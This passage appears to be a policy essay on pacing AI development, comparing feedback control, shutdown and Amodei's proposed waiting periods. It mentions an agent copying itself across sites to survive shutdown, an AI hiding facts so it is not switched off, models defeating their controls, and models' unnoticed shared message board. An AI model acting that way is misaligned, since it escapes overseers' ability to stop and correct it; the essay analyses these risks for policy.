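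The rule would affect many ordinary machines. A commenter on Worley's essay pointed out that factories have used neural networks in feedback loops since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controller may change a setting. Self-driving cars and advanced heating systems use feedback too.

Millidge and Worley are discussing different loops. Millidge wants people to use feedback to steer an AI toward what they intend, while Worley worries about feedback that makes an AI better at pursuing whatever goal it has. A controller can pursue a bad goal effectively, as cruise control does when set to 200 km/h. The dangerous case is a system in which AI does the training and evaluates the results, so that no person can correct the goal. A rule against that would be narrower than a moratorium on closed loops and would not restrict the factories. It could let an AI adjust itself within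 fixed limits but require human approval for changes to its goals, its tests or those limits.

### The case for shutdown

The comparison with reactors, trading halts and emergency buttons also depends on several premises:

1. The AI has a safe state.
2. Someone can stop all of it from one place.
3. Someone notices the danger in time.
4. There is a sound way to decide when to restart.

In one respect, AI fits the first premise better than a reactor does. A model that isn't running gives off no decay heat, and its weights can sit on a disk for years. Stopping it does harm by interrupting whatever people were using it for. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares a model that people depend on to a bank that is too big to fail. People who rely on a system for their income or comfort will resist losing it, and the essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI will matter as much as economic dependence.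 Organisations can make a stop safer by keeping a fallback and practising the switch to it.

The second premise is weaker. An exchange can halt trading because orders pass through it, and a scram acts on one reactor core. But software engineers avoid having a *single point of failure*, so that a service keeps running when one machine loses power. If an agent is running at 20 sites and each attempt to stop a copy has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of stopping every copy is only 36%. If one copy survives and the number doubles every day, there will be 20 again in just over four days. The premise is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for an agent that can copy itself elsewhere.

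Timely detection is difficult for shutdown too, although a stop can tolerate more delay than proportional feedback. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats a rapid increase in a system's power and a failure to notice it as aspects of the same problem, since early warning can make up for a slow response. The limit on aτ for shutdown, ln(L/d), quantifies this trade-off. But a circuit breaker responds to a public price, while the relevant facts about an AI may be hidden inside it. An AI may also have a reason to hide them, because it can often do its task better if nobody switches it off. Traders who sell before a halt have the same kind of incentive.

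A trading halt can end after 15 minutes because investors may have learned something in the meantime. A stored AI model does not change while it is shut down, so a restart should depend on what engineers have found or fixed. None of the usual comparisons provides a ready-made test for deciding when to restart. A reactor's operators know what normal operation looks like, but a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

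### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposals fall between feedback and shutdown because they would periodically pause part of AI development while people checked the results. In September 2026, Amodei argued that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

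Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a possible law under which a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen this period. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a block would be a trip threshold, whereas the waiting period would apply to every major new model.

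Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

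*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod". The waiting period more closely resembles a reactor's delayed neutrons, because it makes part of the chain reaction wait. Either delay does little if the growth can continue without the part that waits, as when older models keep AI research going at nearly the same speed.

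Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken about 46 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays them by about 14 days, whereas stopping research completely would have delayed them by 60.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects with a much more detailed model. The figures below are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

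| Measure | What stops | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | One main training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Using the newest model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Using the newest model for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |

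Lifland thinks the 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep applying them as AI improves, and all the estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Still, the effect is small because research continues during the wait, and that reason doesn't depend on the details of the model.

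*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can set one company back against its competitors and still have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A waiting period also gives testers time to find faults before a model helps to build its successor, so it could be worthwhile even if it hardly slowed research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each saved version of a model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because faults involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory take longer to appear. Training would continue during the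 wait, because stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and progress in methods would still accumulate.

This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the proposal differs from the pause Millidge describes. If training continues, the model can change while testers are still examining an older version. OpenAI didn't notice its models' shared message board for months, which also suggests that 14 days, or even 90, may be too short to find some faults. Companies could test this by planting known faults in models and recording how long evaluators take to find them.

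Some critics think Amodei should stop instead of slowing down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 85 doesn't help much if the driver can't see the edge. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. The driver's problem is detecting the edge, since any speed is too fast if the car can't stop within the distance the driver can see. Like the rocket analogy, this one can't show where the edge is or whether there is one.

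Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that competition with China matters but would still pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, resuming slowly if that failed. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland also prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to rules based on judging whether a model is safe enough. Such limits would reduce the growth rate without anyone having to measure alignment first, which is a considerable advantage while the measurements are so poor.

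*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the more basic assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with current systems but does not expect them to be enough for superintelligence. Success with current systems is weak evidence that safeguards would work for superintelligence if more capable systems would be better at defeating their controls.

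Another question is who operates the controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. The proposed law would partly address this concern by involving government agencies and outside evaluators, but Anthropic's current delay does not. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei says the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic's restart decision would be easier to trust if the company published in advance the test results the model must achieve and let the independent evaluators already working with it report whether the model had achieved them.
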